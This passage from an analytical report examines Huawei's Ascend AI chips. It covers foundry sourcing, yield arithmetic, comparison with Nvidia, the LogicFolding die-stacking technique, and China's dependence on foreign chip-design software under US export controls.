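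Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's purchases through Sophgo were worth about $500 million allows a rough check on the number of dies. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, that would buy 50,000 wafers. A standard wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm², so Huawei's wafers would have held 4 million dies, including defective ones. If 63 per cent of them worked, a plausible share for TSMC at this size, Huawei would have received about 2.5 million working dies. That is in the middle of the published range, and a modest change in the wafer price or the yield would move it to either end. The reported fine is also consistent with the $500 million estimate, since the law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions and Reuters' sources spoke of $1 billion or more. By April 2025 the Commerce Department had taken no public action against TSMC.

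### What the Ascend 910C contains

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 was the Ascend 910C. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had completed its first analyses of the chip. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TechInsights said in October that it had found parts from all three companies in several samples. TSMC had made the logic dies, and Samsung and SK Hynix had made the older-generation memory.

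TSMC did not dispute the finding. In a statement quoted in Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, it said that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production and sales had stopped since then. Huawei was therefore building its leading product from a stock of foreign-made dies, though the design was still its own. HiSilicon had the same engineers before and after the Sophgo orders, and once it had access to TSMC's 7 nm process, it could again offer a chip with three quarters of the H100's peak 16-bit speed.

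A few samples can't show how many 910Cs contain TSMC dies. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made nearly all the dies for the 910B and 910C, and SMIC few or none. Patel and colleagues disagree. In September 2025, they expected SMIC to produce enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But they also wrote that Ascend output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the stock of TSMC dies, which they expected to run out by mid-2026.

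If both foundries did make these dies, HiSilicon probably had to prepare two layouts, since each foundry's process requires its own. That would be considerable extra work for its engineers, but Huawei would gain a second source for the same product.

SemiAnalysis also believes that Huawei has kept some access to TSMC for other products. In the same article, Patel and colleagues write that TSMC made Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor on its 5 nm process, and that shell companies probably order Huawei's network switches from TSMC. If they are right about the Kunpeng, HiSilicon kept designing for processes more advanced than any at SMIC. The evidence for these claims is weaker than for the 910C, where an independent laboratory identified the silicon.

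### The same processor core from two factories

The Kirin 9000S allows a comparison between SMIC and a foreign foundry with much of the design held constant. Phone chips usually combine a few large, fast processor cores with several small ones that save power. For the small ones, Huawei licensed Arm's A510 core, which Qualcomm also used in its 2022 Snapdragon 8 Gen 1. SMIC made Huawei's chip on N+2, a 7 nm process, while Samsung made Qualcomm's on 4LPX, which, judging by its name, is a full generation newer.

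In 2023 Patel and colleagues reported that the two versions of the core had effectively the same speed and power consumption. They concluded that SMIC's process was better than most people in the West realized. The Kirin's small cores therefore lost little by being made by SMIC rather than Samsung.

The test is less strict than it sounds, because a licence fixes the logic of the core but each company still chooses the layout, cache, voltage and clock rate. Samsung's process was also a weak benchmark. Its yields were poor, and phones with the same Qualcomm chip could differ by more than 10 per cent once they had warmed up. A comparison with a TSMC chip would be more demanding. The result for a small phone core also doesn't carry over to a die several times the size of a whole phone chip.

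The result helps in judging the rest of the Kirin 9000S, for which Huawei designed its own large cores and graphics processor. Patel and colleagues rate the chip as similar in overall speed and power consumption to Qualcomm chips one to two years older, including the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1. If the two factories gave their customers transistors of similar quality, HiSilicon's circuits were about as good as Qualcomm's had been a year earlier. HiSilicon had an extra year but used a less dense process.

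### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

The Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, while its predecessor, the 910C, has two of about 665 mm², so the 950 has 40 per cent less logic silicon. Huawei might accept this when it moves from TSMC to SMIC because yield is exp(−area × defect density), which means that smaller dies have a higher yield at any given defect density.

Huawei and SMIC don't publish their yields, so the calculation has to assume a defect density. Epoch AI assumes a 70 per cent yield for a 137 mm² phone chip, which corresponds to −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Patel and colleagues heard a lower figure of about 0.14 for SMIC's N+2 process in 2023, and they put TSMC's N5 and N6 processes at about half that. The table uses all three values.

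| Die area | Example | 0.26 defects per cm² (assumes 70% at 137 mm²) | 0.14 (hearsay, SMIC N+2) | 0.07 (TSMC N5 and N6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | Kirin 9020 | 70% | 83% | 91% |
| 400 mm² | Ascend 950 | 35% | 57% | 76% |
| 665 mm² | Ascend 910C | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 800 mm² | Close to the largest possible die | 12% | 33% | 57% |

Dies of 400 mm² yield better than dies of 665 mm² in every column, but the benefit is smaller at factories with fewer defects. The smaller size doubles the working silicon from each wafer at 0.26 defects per square centimetre, adds 45 per cent at 0.14, and adds only 20 per cent at TSMC's rate. A designer with TSMC's yields therefore has much less reason to give up large dies.

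The table also shows why SemiAnalysis could call SMIC's yields good in 2023 and poor in 2025. In 2023 it was writing about a phone chip, and in 2025 mainly about Ascend dies. At the same defect density of 0.14, 83 per cent of SMIC's small dies would work, but only 39 per cent of its large ones. Patel and colleagues add that this made phone chips better business for SMIC, so it gave Ascend dies a relatively small share of its capacity.

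Actual losses may be smaller than the formula suggests, because designers can add spare circuits to a chip and switch off the parts that fail. As CSIS explains, a defect in an Nvidia chip usually lowers its performance or disables a spare component without ruining the chip. This helps large dies most, because they have the most defects. The figures for the 950 also involve a newer SMIC process, N+3, whose defect rate could be higher than N+2's.

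Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of the slower memory, which moves 1.6 terabytes per second. Epoch AI thinks this memory isn't HBM, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has up to 144 gigabytes of memory and moves 4 terabytes per second, 25 per cent more than the 910C.

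### The gap between the 950 and Nvidia's B300

Nvidia's B300 has a peak speed of 13.5 PFLOPS (quadrillion operations per second) when it calculates with 4-bit numbers. The Ascend 950 reaches 2 PFLOPS, so the gap is 6.75-fold. Epoch AI attributes it to die area, transistor density and other factors, among them the design of the matrix units, clock speed, power and data paths. Because peak speed grows with the number of transistors, the first two can be divided out:

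6.75 = area factor × density factor × remainder

The B300 has two logic dies, each near the maximum size of about 850 mm². If each is 800 mm², the B300 has twice the 950's silicon area, so the area factor is 2.0. At the maximum size, the factor would be 2.1.

Transistor density is harder to compare. Epoch AI gives 113 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's N+3 process and 224 million for TSMC's N3P, a ratio of 1.98. But Nvidia uses N3P for Rubin, the generation after the B300, so this ratio is too high for the B300 and serves as an upper limit. Nvidia's published total of 208 billion transistors for the B300's two dies implies an average of about 130 million per square millimetre, or 1.15 times SMIC's figure.

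| Assumption about the B300's density | Area factor | Density factor | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as SMIC's N+3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 130 million transistors per mm² | 2.0 | 1.15 | 2.9 |
| Same as TSMC's N3P | 2.0 | 1.98 | 1.7 |

The middle row mixes the average density of a finished chip with the density quoted for a process, which is usually higher. The term is even more uncertain because Huawei gives a density of 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the Kirin 9030 Pro. SMIC makes this phone chip on its N+3 process, according to a teardown announced on TechInsights' *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* page. If Huawei's figure were comparable with Nvidia's average, SMIC's process would be the denser one and the remainder would rise to about 4.

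Design explains at most the remainder, whatever its exact size, because the remainder also includes the effects of clock speed and power, which depend on manufacturing as well as design. Better transistors switch faster for the same power, so a chip moved from SMIC to TSMC could run faster without any change to its architecture.

Some of the remainder also reflects Nvidia's emphasis on 4-bit arithmetic. The B200, the chip before the B300, has about three times the 910C's 16-bit speed, or roughly 2.3 PFLOPS. If speed doubles each time the number length halves, the B200 would reach about 4.5 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and 9 with 4-bit numbers. The B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, which is 50% more. Nvidia probably enlarged the circuits for 4-bit work, which is a real design advantage, but only in that format. With 8-bit numbers the 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS, so the gap would be about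 4.5-fold if the B300 is as fast as the B200 in that format. Dividing by the same area and density factors as in the middle row leaves a remainder of about 2.

The area factor is mostly due to manufacturing, even though HiSilicon's engineers chose the die size. In the yield table, 57 per cent of 800 mm² dies work at TSMC's defect rate, compared with 12 per cent at the rate assumed for SMIC.

### The roadmap to 2029

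Huawei published its plans for the 950, 960 and 970 in September 2025. At its annual summit in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, its rotating chairman Wang Tao announced an earlier launch date for one of them and added another chip, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The table's speeds for chips after the 950 are based on Huawei's statement that each generation will have roughly double the computing power of the one before. The processes in the table are those Epoch AI expects.

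| Chip | Date | SMIC process | Peak 4-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | N+3 | 2 PFLOPS |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | N+3 | 2 PFLOPS |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027, previously late 2027 | N+3 | About 4 PFLOPS |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | N+3 | About 4 PFLOPS |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | Probably N+4 | About 8 PFLOPS |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | Unknown | About 16 PFLOPS |

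The earlier date for the 960DT would narrow the projected gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI projected that the gap in peak speed would widen to 17.5-fold in 2027, the ratio of Rubin's 35 PFLOPS to the 950's 2. Against a 960DT with 4 PFLOPS, it would be about nine-fold. But Wang's dates are announced plans, and according to The Straits Times he didn't address how Huawei would overcome its manufacturing bottlenecks.

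Smaller transistors will contribute little to the planned gains. Peak speed is supposed to rise four-fold from the 950 to the 970, but the move to N+4 should raise transistor density by only about 20 per cent. The remaining 3.3-fold increase has to come from more silicon or a better architecture. If it all came from silicon, a 970 would need nearly 2,700 mm² of logic, or between six and seven dies of the 950's size. Epoch AI therefore calls the roadmap largely a packaging roadmap. Each chip would use more of SMIC's wafers, and the packaging companies would have to join more parts without damaging them.

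### Does the 950's lower peak show a manufacturing ceiling?

The 950 scores lower than the 910C, the chip it replaces, on total processing performance, the measure that US export rules use. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it calculates with. The 910C's 752 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers give about 12,000, and the 950's 1,000 TFLOPS with 8-bit numbers give 8,000, a third less. McGuire argues that this apparent decline could mean that SMIC is struggling to make powerful AI chips in quantity. On this reading, Huawei reached the 910C's level with TSMC's help and can't match it with chips made in China.

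The change in die size supports him. In 2023 Patel and colleagues predicted that within two years SMIC would probably be able to produce large one-piece dies for AI. When Huawei began to depend on SMIC for its main AI chip, it chose dies 40 per cent smaller.

Epoch AI also attributes the smaller dies to yield, but it sees more deliberate planning in the rest of the chip. Huawei put scarce fast memory only into the 950DT, which is meant for decode, the stage in which a model writes its answer, and it made the 950PR for prefill. Total processing performance is a poor guide to how well the chips do this work, because developers who run finished models can often use shorter number formats. The 910C doesn't natively support 8-bit floating-point numbers. Compared with the 910C's 16-bit rate, the 950 is a third faster in 8-bit floating-point work and 2.7 times as fast with 4-bit numbers.

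The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Huawei chose smaller dies, but SMIC's defect rate made that choice attractive. The 950 has about 10 per cent more total processing performance per square millimetre of logic than the 910C, so its lower total performance comes entirely from having less silicon. HiSilicon also used some of the remaining area for circuits that make the chip easier to program.

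Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950 and run twice as fast. If Huawei delivers it in large numbers, N+3 can't have capped performance at the 950's level, and the limit must have been the amount of good silicon Huawei could spare for each chip. A long delay or a very small production run would favour McGuire's interpretation.

### LogicFolding

SMIC can't print transistors as small as TSMC's, so Huawei plans to fit more transistors into the same footprint by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The dies lie face to face, and a single circuit block can extend across both. The head of Huawei's semiconductor business, He Tingbo, presented the technique in May 2026.

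Stacking shortens the wires inside a chip, because a signal that would have crossed the die sideways can travel a short distance up or down instead. This can let a processor run faster, since its slowest signal path limits its speed. Shorter wires also need fewer buffers, the small circuits that refresh a signal along the way. Huawei also hopes to bond memory directly onto logic. At present, data enter a die through its edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area and the number of arithmetic units it can hold, but only doubles the length of its edges. If connections were spread over the whole face of the die, their number would grow as fast as the number of arithmetic units.

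The method depends on hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two dies directly, without solder. The first product to use LogicFolding is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in a folding phone on 7 September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, Huawei says the pads are 1.5 micrometres apart and number about 50 million. The two figures are consistent, since a die of 120 mm² has room for 53 million pads at that distance. AMD, an American chip designer, used 9 micrometres when it first stacked cache memory on its processors, which allows one thirty-sixth as many connections in the same area.

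The Chinese review channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut the chip open, and the analyst Kurnal published photographs of both dies. The upper die holds most of the computing circuits and the lower one holds mainly caches and external connections, so Huawei has folded only part of the logic. This keeps the hottest circuits on one layer and may also save capacity on SMIC's best process. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* offers one reading of the photographs, that SMIC made the upper die on N+3 and the lower on the older N+2.

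Huawei reports that density rose 54 per cent, from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, although 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, a Bulgarian launch report, puts the gain at 28 per cent. The two stacked dies have a combined area of over 240 mm², 70 per cent more than the previous chip. If Huawei's densities apply to the whole chip, the new one has only about 30 per cent more transistors. Stacking saves space in the package and shortens the wires, but it increases the number of wafers Huawei needs.

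Huawei reports that a large processor core uses 41 per cent less power at equal performance, comparing the new core at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts with the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. The power a circuit uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock rate and to the square of its voltage, so these settings alone would save about 39 per cent. Folding contributes mainly by letting the core do the same work at the lower settings. Huawei also reports a 13 per cent higher clock rate, but only at the full 1.1 volts, so a phone can't have both gains at once.

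IT之家 reports that analysts at the research firm Bernstein call the technique an underrated breakthrough that has cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three. But Ian Cutress, chief analyst at More Than Moore, said the scaling theory behind it repackages what the industry has always done. Qualcomm has agreed to license Huawei patents, and Bloomberg reported that some of them underlie LogicFolding, but neither company has named the patents.

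Phones are the easier place to start stacking dies because their chips are small. With Epoch AI's assumed yield of 70 per cent per die, 49 per cent of two-die stacks would have two good dies. For 800 mm² dies, with a yield of 12 per cent, the share would be between 1 and 2 per cent. These figures assume that the factory doesn't test the dies before bonding them. If it did, and stacked only the good ones, it would still have to make about 16 large dies for every stack.

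Heat is the other reason. An Ascend chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and in a stack, heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other. Large dies also bend more and are harder to align and to supply with power. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, so its suppliers can practise on many small chips. Even the small chips may be difficult to make, since Huawei uses the 9050 Pro only in its most expensive models.

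Huawei plans to refine LogicFolding over several generations of phone chips, and Epoch AI expects the first stacked Ascend, the 990, in 2030. China can still import most of the equipment for joining two layers. Taller stacks require vertical connections through the silicon, and US export controls cover some of the machines that make them. Engineers also need design software that can lay out one circuit across two dies.

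Nvidia will probably stack logic before Huawei does. Its Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly use stacked dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, while the unstacked Ascend 970 of the same year would hold 137 million. TSMC's process alone would give Nvidia about twice the density, and the second layer accounts for the rest of the gap. Huawei could match the gain from the second layer in 2030 if it manages to fold an entire Ascend die.

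## Foreign design software and licensed circuits in Chinese chips

HiSilicon's engineers design the Ascend chips, but they need electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a design into a layout. Many Chinese chips also contain IP cores, which are ready-made circuit designs, licensed from abroad. These two inputs are the best evidence that China depends on other countries for design as well as for manufacturing. The United States has jurisdiction over most of the software, and for about six weeks in 2025 it required the leading vendors to have a licence to sell their software to China.

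### What the software does

Engineers need 12 to 24 months to take a chip of 7 nm or smaller from a first description of its logic to a finished layout, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). They write the description in a language that resembles a programming language. A synthesis program translates it into logic gates, using a library of small standard circuits prepared for the foundry's process. A place-and-route program then positions the gates and connects them with billions of wires. Finding an arrangement that is fast and compact enough usually takes dozens of attempts over two to three months.

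Before the foundry accepts the layout, engineers run final checks called sign-off. One program calculates whether every signal arrives in time, and another calculates whether every part of the chip receives a steady voltage. A third compares the layout with the intended circuit and with the foundry's rules.

About 65 per cent of design time goes to verification, which tests whether the logic does what its designers intended. Simulating a whole chip in software is slow, so companies also load the design onto emulators, machines that behave like the future chip. Emulation takes 6 to 12 months for a leading AI chip. Manufacturing a chip again because of a design error costs $50–100 million and delays it by another 6 to 12 months.

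The table combines the market shares that Kundojjala and colleagues give with the tools that two Chinese vendors, Empyrean and Univista, offer.

| Task | Leading foreign programs and their shares | Chinese tools |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Synopsys VCS (45–50%), Cadence Xcelium (40–45%) | Univista; Empyrean's Hima Sim, launched in 2025 |
| Synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler (84–85%) | Specialized programs from smaller firms |
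| Place and route | Synopsys Fusion Compiler, Cadence Innovus | None among Empyrean's launches of 2025 |
| Timing sign-off | Synopsys PrimeTime (over 90%) | Empyrean's Hima Time, launched in 2025 |
| Physical verification | Siemens Calibre (over 85%) | Empyrean's Argus, certified for 28 nm |
| Analogue circuits | Cadence Virtuoso | Empyrean's full set, with a simulator certified for 4 nm |

These programs are useful only if they have accurate data about the factory. At 3 nm, a foundry imposes more than 25,000 rules, such as how close two wires may run. The timing program also needs data on how fast the transistors switch at high and low temperatures and voltages, and on wafers that turn out slightly better or worse than average. Engineers checked five to seven combinations of these conditions at 28 nm and check 20 to 30 or more at 3 nm.

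Foundries therefore begin preparing this data with EDA vendors about two years before a process enters production. They also tell customers which programs to use for the final checks. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a clean result from Siemens's Calibre. A Chinese vendor could write an equally good program and still find few customers until a foundry certifies it. Customers also hesitate to replace even one program, because a change at one stage forces them to repeat all the later stages.

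### How far Chinese vendors have come

TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025) puts the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens at 74 per cent of the world market for chip design software in 2024. Kundojjala and colleagues put it above 85 per cent for 2025, partly because Synopsys had by then bought the simulation company Ansys.

The three companies, with Ansys included, held 82.5 per cent of the Chinese market in 2024, according to *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起* (Wu and Hu, 2025), a report by analysts at the broker China Galaxy Securities. The American company Keysight held another 3.3 per cent. That leaves at most 14 per cent for all Chinese vendors together, including 5.9 per cent for Empyrean, the largest. TrendForce's estimate that China supplied slightly more than 10 per cent of its own EDA software in 2024 fits within that limit.

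Even these shares overstate how much Chinese software goes into AI chips. Empyrean's strongest product is its set of display-panel tools, which more than 90 per cent of Chinese panel makers use. AI chips consist mainly of digital logic, where Empyrean is weaker. Empyrean launched four programs for digital verification and sign-off in 2025 and now covers 80 per cent of the main types of digital tool, according to the summary of its annual report, *2025 年年度报告摘要* (2026).

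A company can cover a type of tool without matching the best program of that type, and digital designers still need the missing 20 per cent. Foundry certification is a stricter measure than coverage because the foundry tests the program against its own process. Empyrean's circuit simulator is certified for 8, 5 and 4 nm, though the 4 nm certificate almost certainly comes from a foreign foundry, since no Chinese foundry mass-produces chips at 4 nm. Empyrean's physical verification program, the counterpart to Calibre, is certified only for 28 nm, several generations behind the process SMIC uses for Ascend chips.

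Wu and Hu are slightly more favourable, citing an assessment that Chinese digital tools generally work at 14 nm and some at 7 nm. They note that different vendors' programs use different data formats, so a customer can't easily combine the best ones into a complete set. For designs at 5 nm and below, they put the foreign share of the Chinese market at 90 per cent.

Univista, founded by former employees of Synopsys and Cadence, fills some of the gaps. It launched nearly 40 products in its first five years. The trade publication EE Times China, cited by TrendForce, considers Univista the only Chinese vendor with a full set of tools for verifying digital chips.

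Empyrean is much smaller than Synopsys, so catching up will probably take years. Empyrean's revenue in 2025 was 1.32 billion yuan, or roughly $185 million. Synopsys spends about 35 per cent of its $7.05 billion revenue on research and development, and that spending alone is 13 times Empyrean's entire revenue.

### The restriction of May to July 2025

In late May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens by letter that they needed a licence to supply EDA software to China. The letters to Cadence and Siemens were dated 23 May. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year (Synopsys, 2025). The Bureau withdrew the requirement on 2 July, according to company statements quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). The restriction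 lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys.

Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that export control letters of this kind normally name particular customers, whereas these covered every party located in China. They applied to two broad classes of design software and technology, whatever kind of chip the customer was designing. The law firm connects the letters with negotiations over China's exports of rare earth minerals. Trivium China (2025), a consultancy, also saw them as a bargaining move. It argued that a lasting ban would have been disproportionately disruptive because Chinese chip designers depend so heavily on these tools.

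The restriction ended before any comparable disruption could appear. The letters blocked only updates, fixes and support, not the use of software already installed in China. A team in the middle of an 18-month project could keep using the version it had. The restriction lasted between 5 and 11 per cent of the time needed to design one advanced chip, so even a serious slowdown would barely have been visible in the products that reached the market.

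A long ban would be different because EDA vendors now mostly sell time-limited licences. Kundojjala and colleagues write that customers who stop paying lose access entirely. If every Chinese customer had a three-year licence and the expiry dates were evenly spread, fewer than 4 per cent of the licences would expire within 40 days, but half would within 18 months.

Sales figures don't show a rush to Chinese software either. Empyrean's revenue grew by 21 per cent in 2024 but by only 8 per cent in 2025, the year of the restriction. Synopsys's revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell by 22 per cent in its 2025 financial year, and its managers said that customers it was barred from serving were turning to local suppliers. Yet the China business of Cadence, its American rival, grew faster than Cadence had forecast. Some of Synopsys's lost revenue may therefore have gone to Cadence, and some was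 due to controls that predated the letters.

These older controls also make the episode a poor test for AI chips. Wu and Hu's chronology begins in 2018 and 2019, when the United States put ZTE and Huawei under restrictions that cut off their EDA supplies. In August 2022 the United States restricted software for designing gate-all-around transistors, a newer type that SMIC doesn't use in its 7 nm process. It added Biren and Moore Threads to the Entity List in October 2023. Since December 2024, vendors have needed a licence if they know a customer will use their software to design advanced chips. The 2025 letters therefore changed more for companies designing ordinary chips than for Huawei and other AI chip designers already under restrictions.

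For the same reason, the withdrawal restored less access than it seemed to. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) announced that Siemens had restored full access to both classes of software, subject to the export laws that still applied. Wu and Hu write that tools for processes below 7 nm remained under strict control.

On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced that export controls on all critical software would start on 1 November, but the government had not imposed them by late December. Kundojjala and colleagues' chronology of the controls, published in May 2026, ends in 2025, so it does not show whether the software controls took effect in 2026.

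### How Huawei kept designing

Huawei has had no normal access to American EDA vendors since 2019, which makes it a longer test of designing chips without them than the 40 days of 2025. In that time it has released the Ascend 910B and 950 and several generations of Kirin phone chips. Its engineers must therefore have had software good enough for 7 nm processes, though outsiders don't know which programs they used.

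Old copies of American programs could explain much of Huawei's continued ability to design advanced chips. By early 2016 Synopsys claimed that every completed 7 nm design had used its tools, and Huawei's HiSilicon had a 5 nm chip in production at TSMC in 2020. Software that Huawei bought before the ban could therefore handle transistors at least as small as those SMIC makes today. SMIC's processes have also changed slowly, so old design software has stayed useful for longer. Huawei would still need SMIC's process data in a format that the old programs can read, and it would have to work around any software faults itself. If its licences have expired, it may also be using pirated copies, which Grunewald and Phenicie considered possible for Chinese designers in general.

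Huawei has also developed its own design tools. In March 2023 its rotating chairman Xu Zhijun said that Huawei and Chinese software companies had created EDA tools for 14 nm and above, and would finish testing them that year. Even if this is true, such tools would not be enough for an Ascend chip, which needs a 7 nm process. Patel and colleagues wrote later in 2023 that Huawei was investing massively in domestic EDA, but that most Chinese AI chips were still designed with American software.

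Unnamed sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales up* say Huawei works closely with Empyrean to develop tools and verify circuits, although Huawei isn't believed to own shares in the company. In October 2025 Qiyunfang, a subsidiary of the Huawei-linked equipment maker SiCarrier, presented two design programs at a trade fair in Shenzhen. The programs are for drawing circuit diagrams and laying out circuit boards, so they don't replace the software that places transistors on a die.

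The best sign of newer domestic software is Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, whose LogicFolding design spreads one circuit across two dies. Huawei is less likely to have designed it with American programs from 2019, because few companies were dividing logic this way then. Empyrean sells tools for stacked chips and claims to be the only Chinese vendor that covers the whole process from design to verification. Neither company has said publicly whether Huawei used these tools for the Kirin.

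### Licensed blocks and whole foreign designs

A company can use foreign designs to different degrees. It can license only an instruction set, the list of commands a processor understands, and design all the circuits itself. It can also license a finished circuit block to use alongside its own blocks, or take over the design of a whole chip.

The large cores in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone chip follow Arm's Armv9 instruction set, and engineers in France and Britain designed the chip's licensed A510 cores. Patel and colleagues note that the United States has blocked Chinese processor deals with AMD and Intel but has not been able to block them with Arm. They say this is partly because Arm's technology originated in Europe and partly because Arm doesn't directly control its Chinese joint venture.

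The arithmetic units of an Ascend chip are HiSilicon's own Da Vinci cores, so licensed designs matter less there. They are most worth buying for interfaces, the circuits that exchange data with memory and other chips. Interfaces have to send signals very fast with few errors, and a design made for one factory can't simply be moved to another. In its 2025 financial year, Synopsys lost orders to Cadence because it didn't have interface designs ready for Intel's new 18A process.

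A chip designed for SMIC's N+3 process therefore needs interfaces made for that process. American vendors are largely unable to supply them because the 2022 US export controls restrict Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China. Huawei probably designs its own or buys them from Chinese companies.

Univista announced in June 2025 that it had tested a chip with an interface for HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory. The interface reached 9,600 million transfers per second on each data line. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines, so the interface could move about 1.2 terabytes per second per stack. That is three times the Ascend 910C's rate per stack, since the 910C moves 3.2 terabytes per second across eight stacks. The test suggests that Chinese engineers can design fast memory interfaces, though it doesn't guarantee that this one will work reliably in mass production.

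Licensed blocks can also tie a designer to foreign software. Wu and Hu explain that a company that buys a vendor's IP cores usually has to use that vendor's tools with them. Chinese software vendors therefore need their own blocks to offer, and one, Primarius, has set out to buy a Chinese IP company.

Hygon is the clearest case of a Chinese company building on a whole foreign design. In 2016 AMD agreed to license its Zen processor design to joint ventures with a Chinese partner. Hygon's first server processors, released in 2018, closely resembled AMD's own and differed mainly in details such as support for Chinese encryption standards. The United States put Hygon on the Entity List in June 2019, and AMD did not share its later designs, so Hygon has since had to develop the architecture on its own.

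The licence let Hygon start with a modern processor that it had not designed, so its first products are weak evidence of Chinese design skill. The Ascend 910 and the BR100 are better evidence, because their companies designed the arithmetic units themselves. Hygon's licensed design was also for a general-purpose processor, the kind that manages a server while AI chips do most of the arithmetic. Patel and colleagues accuse another company, MetaX, of blatantly copying Nvidia because its AI chips can run programs written for CUDA. This compatibility means MetaX imitated how programs address the chip, but it doesn't prove that the company copied the circuits.

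### What more software would add today

More licences for EDA software would not let Huawei make more of its current chips, because once a layout is finished, SMIC can produce wafers from the same masks for years. According to Epoch AI, the supply of high-bandwidth memory is what limits Huawei's output in 2026.

Better software could still improve the next chip. Cadence reports that an AI program for optimizing layouts cut a die's area by 5 per cent and its power use by 6 per cent for the phone-chip designer MediaTek. It also reports gains of 8 to 11 per cent in a combined measure of speed, power and area for a Samsung design centre in India. Cadence sells the software and chose these examples, so the gains are probably near the top of what a customer can expect.

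Even a 10 per cent gain in useful speed would be small compared with the 6.75-fold difference in peak speed between the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's B300. Poor tools could also delay Huawei by letting more errors through. However, Huawei brought forward the launch of the Ascend 960DT, which would be unlikely if its design software were holding it up.

A lasting cut-off would do more harm to Chinese AI chip designers with better access to American tools. Their finished chips could stay in production, but their licences would begin to expire, and they would have to retrain engineers and repeat work in unfamiliar programs. These problems would get worse as SMIC introduced its N+4 and N+5 processes, because old versions of the software would need new process data and might not support new features.

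A cut-off would also affect the factories. The finest patterns blur when light projects them onto the wafer, so foundries use software to distort the shapes on each mask until they print correctly. Siemens is also strong in this field, and Wu and Hu estimate that Chinese vendors cover 70 per cent of the software that factories use. If SMIC lost access to foreign versions, new masks and yields might suffer first, even for designers with good tools of their own.

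Western export rules also kept the latest EDA programs out of China in the 1980s. From about 1986, the government assigned more than 200 specialists from 17 institutions to write a replacement. The Panda system, completed in 1993, had 28 tools, and Chinese engineers designed nearly 200 chips with it. Wu and Hu estimate that it was then about five years behind foreign software. A similar effort would be harder now, since verifying a 7 nm chip takes 10 to 50 times as much computation as verifying a 28 nm chip with the same number of gates. Even experienced vendors can fail when they rewrite their software. Mentor Graphics, which became Siemens EDA, was the largest vendor in the late 1980s but lost that position when it tried to rewrite all its programs at once.

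The embargo ended in 1994, and Cadence and Synopsys entered the Chinese market with low prices and free software. Chinese EDA development then stagnated for almost 15 years because few customers wanted to pay for a less mature product. Empyrean, which inherited Panda's technology, has the same problem whenever American vendors can sell in China. A lasting ban would hurt Chinese chip designers for several years, but it would give Empyrean and Univista the customers and foundry data they need to improve.

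## How Chinese AI chips perform in use

In the formula C = N × s × u, u is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in real work. An Ascend chip may have a lower u than an Nvidia chip because its architecture suits the work less well, its software schedules the work badly, its network delivers data too slowly, or its parts fail.

Software alone can change u greatly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked how fast several chips ran a new model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. AMD's MI355X became more than 100 times as fast within 26 days, almost entirely because AMD's engineers replaced makeshift routines with ones written for the chip. Even Nvidia's B200, whose software worked from the first day, became about 70 per cent faster in six weeks. A speed measured on an Ascend chip therefore reflects the software available that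 month as much as HiSilicon's hardware.

### The claim that the 910C reaches 60 per cent of an H100

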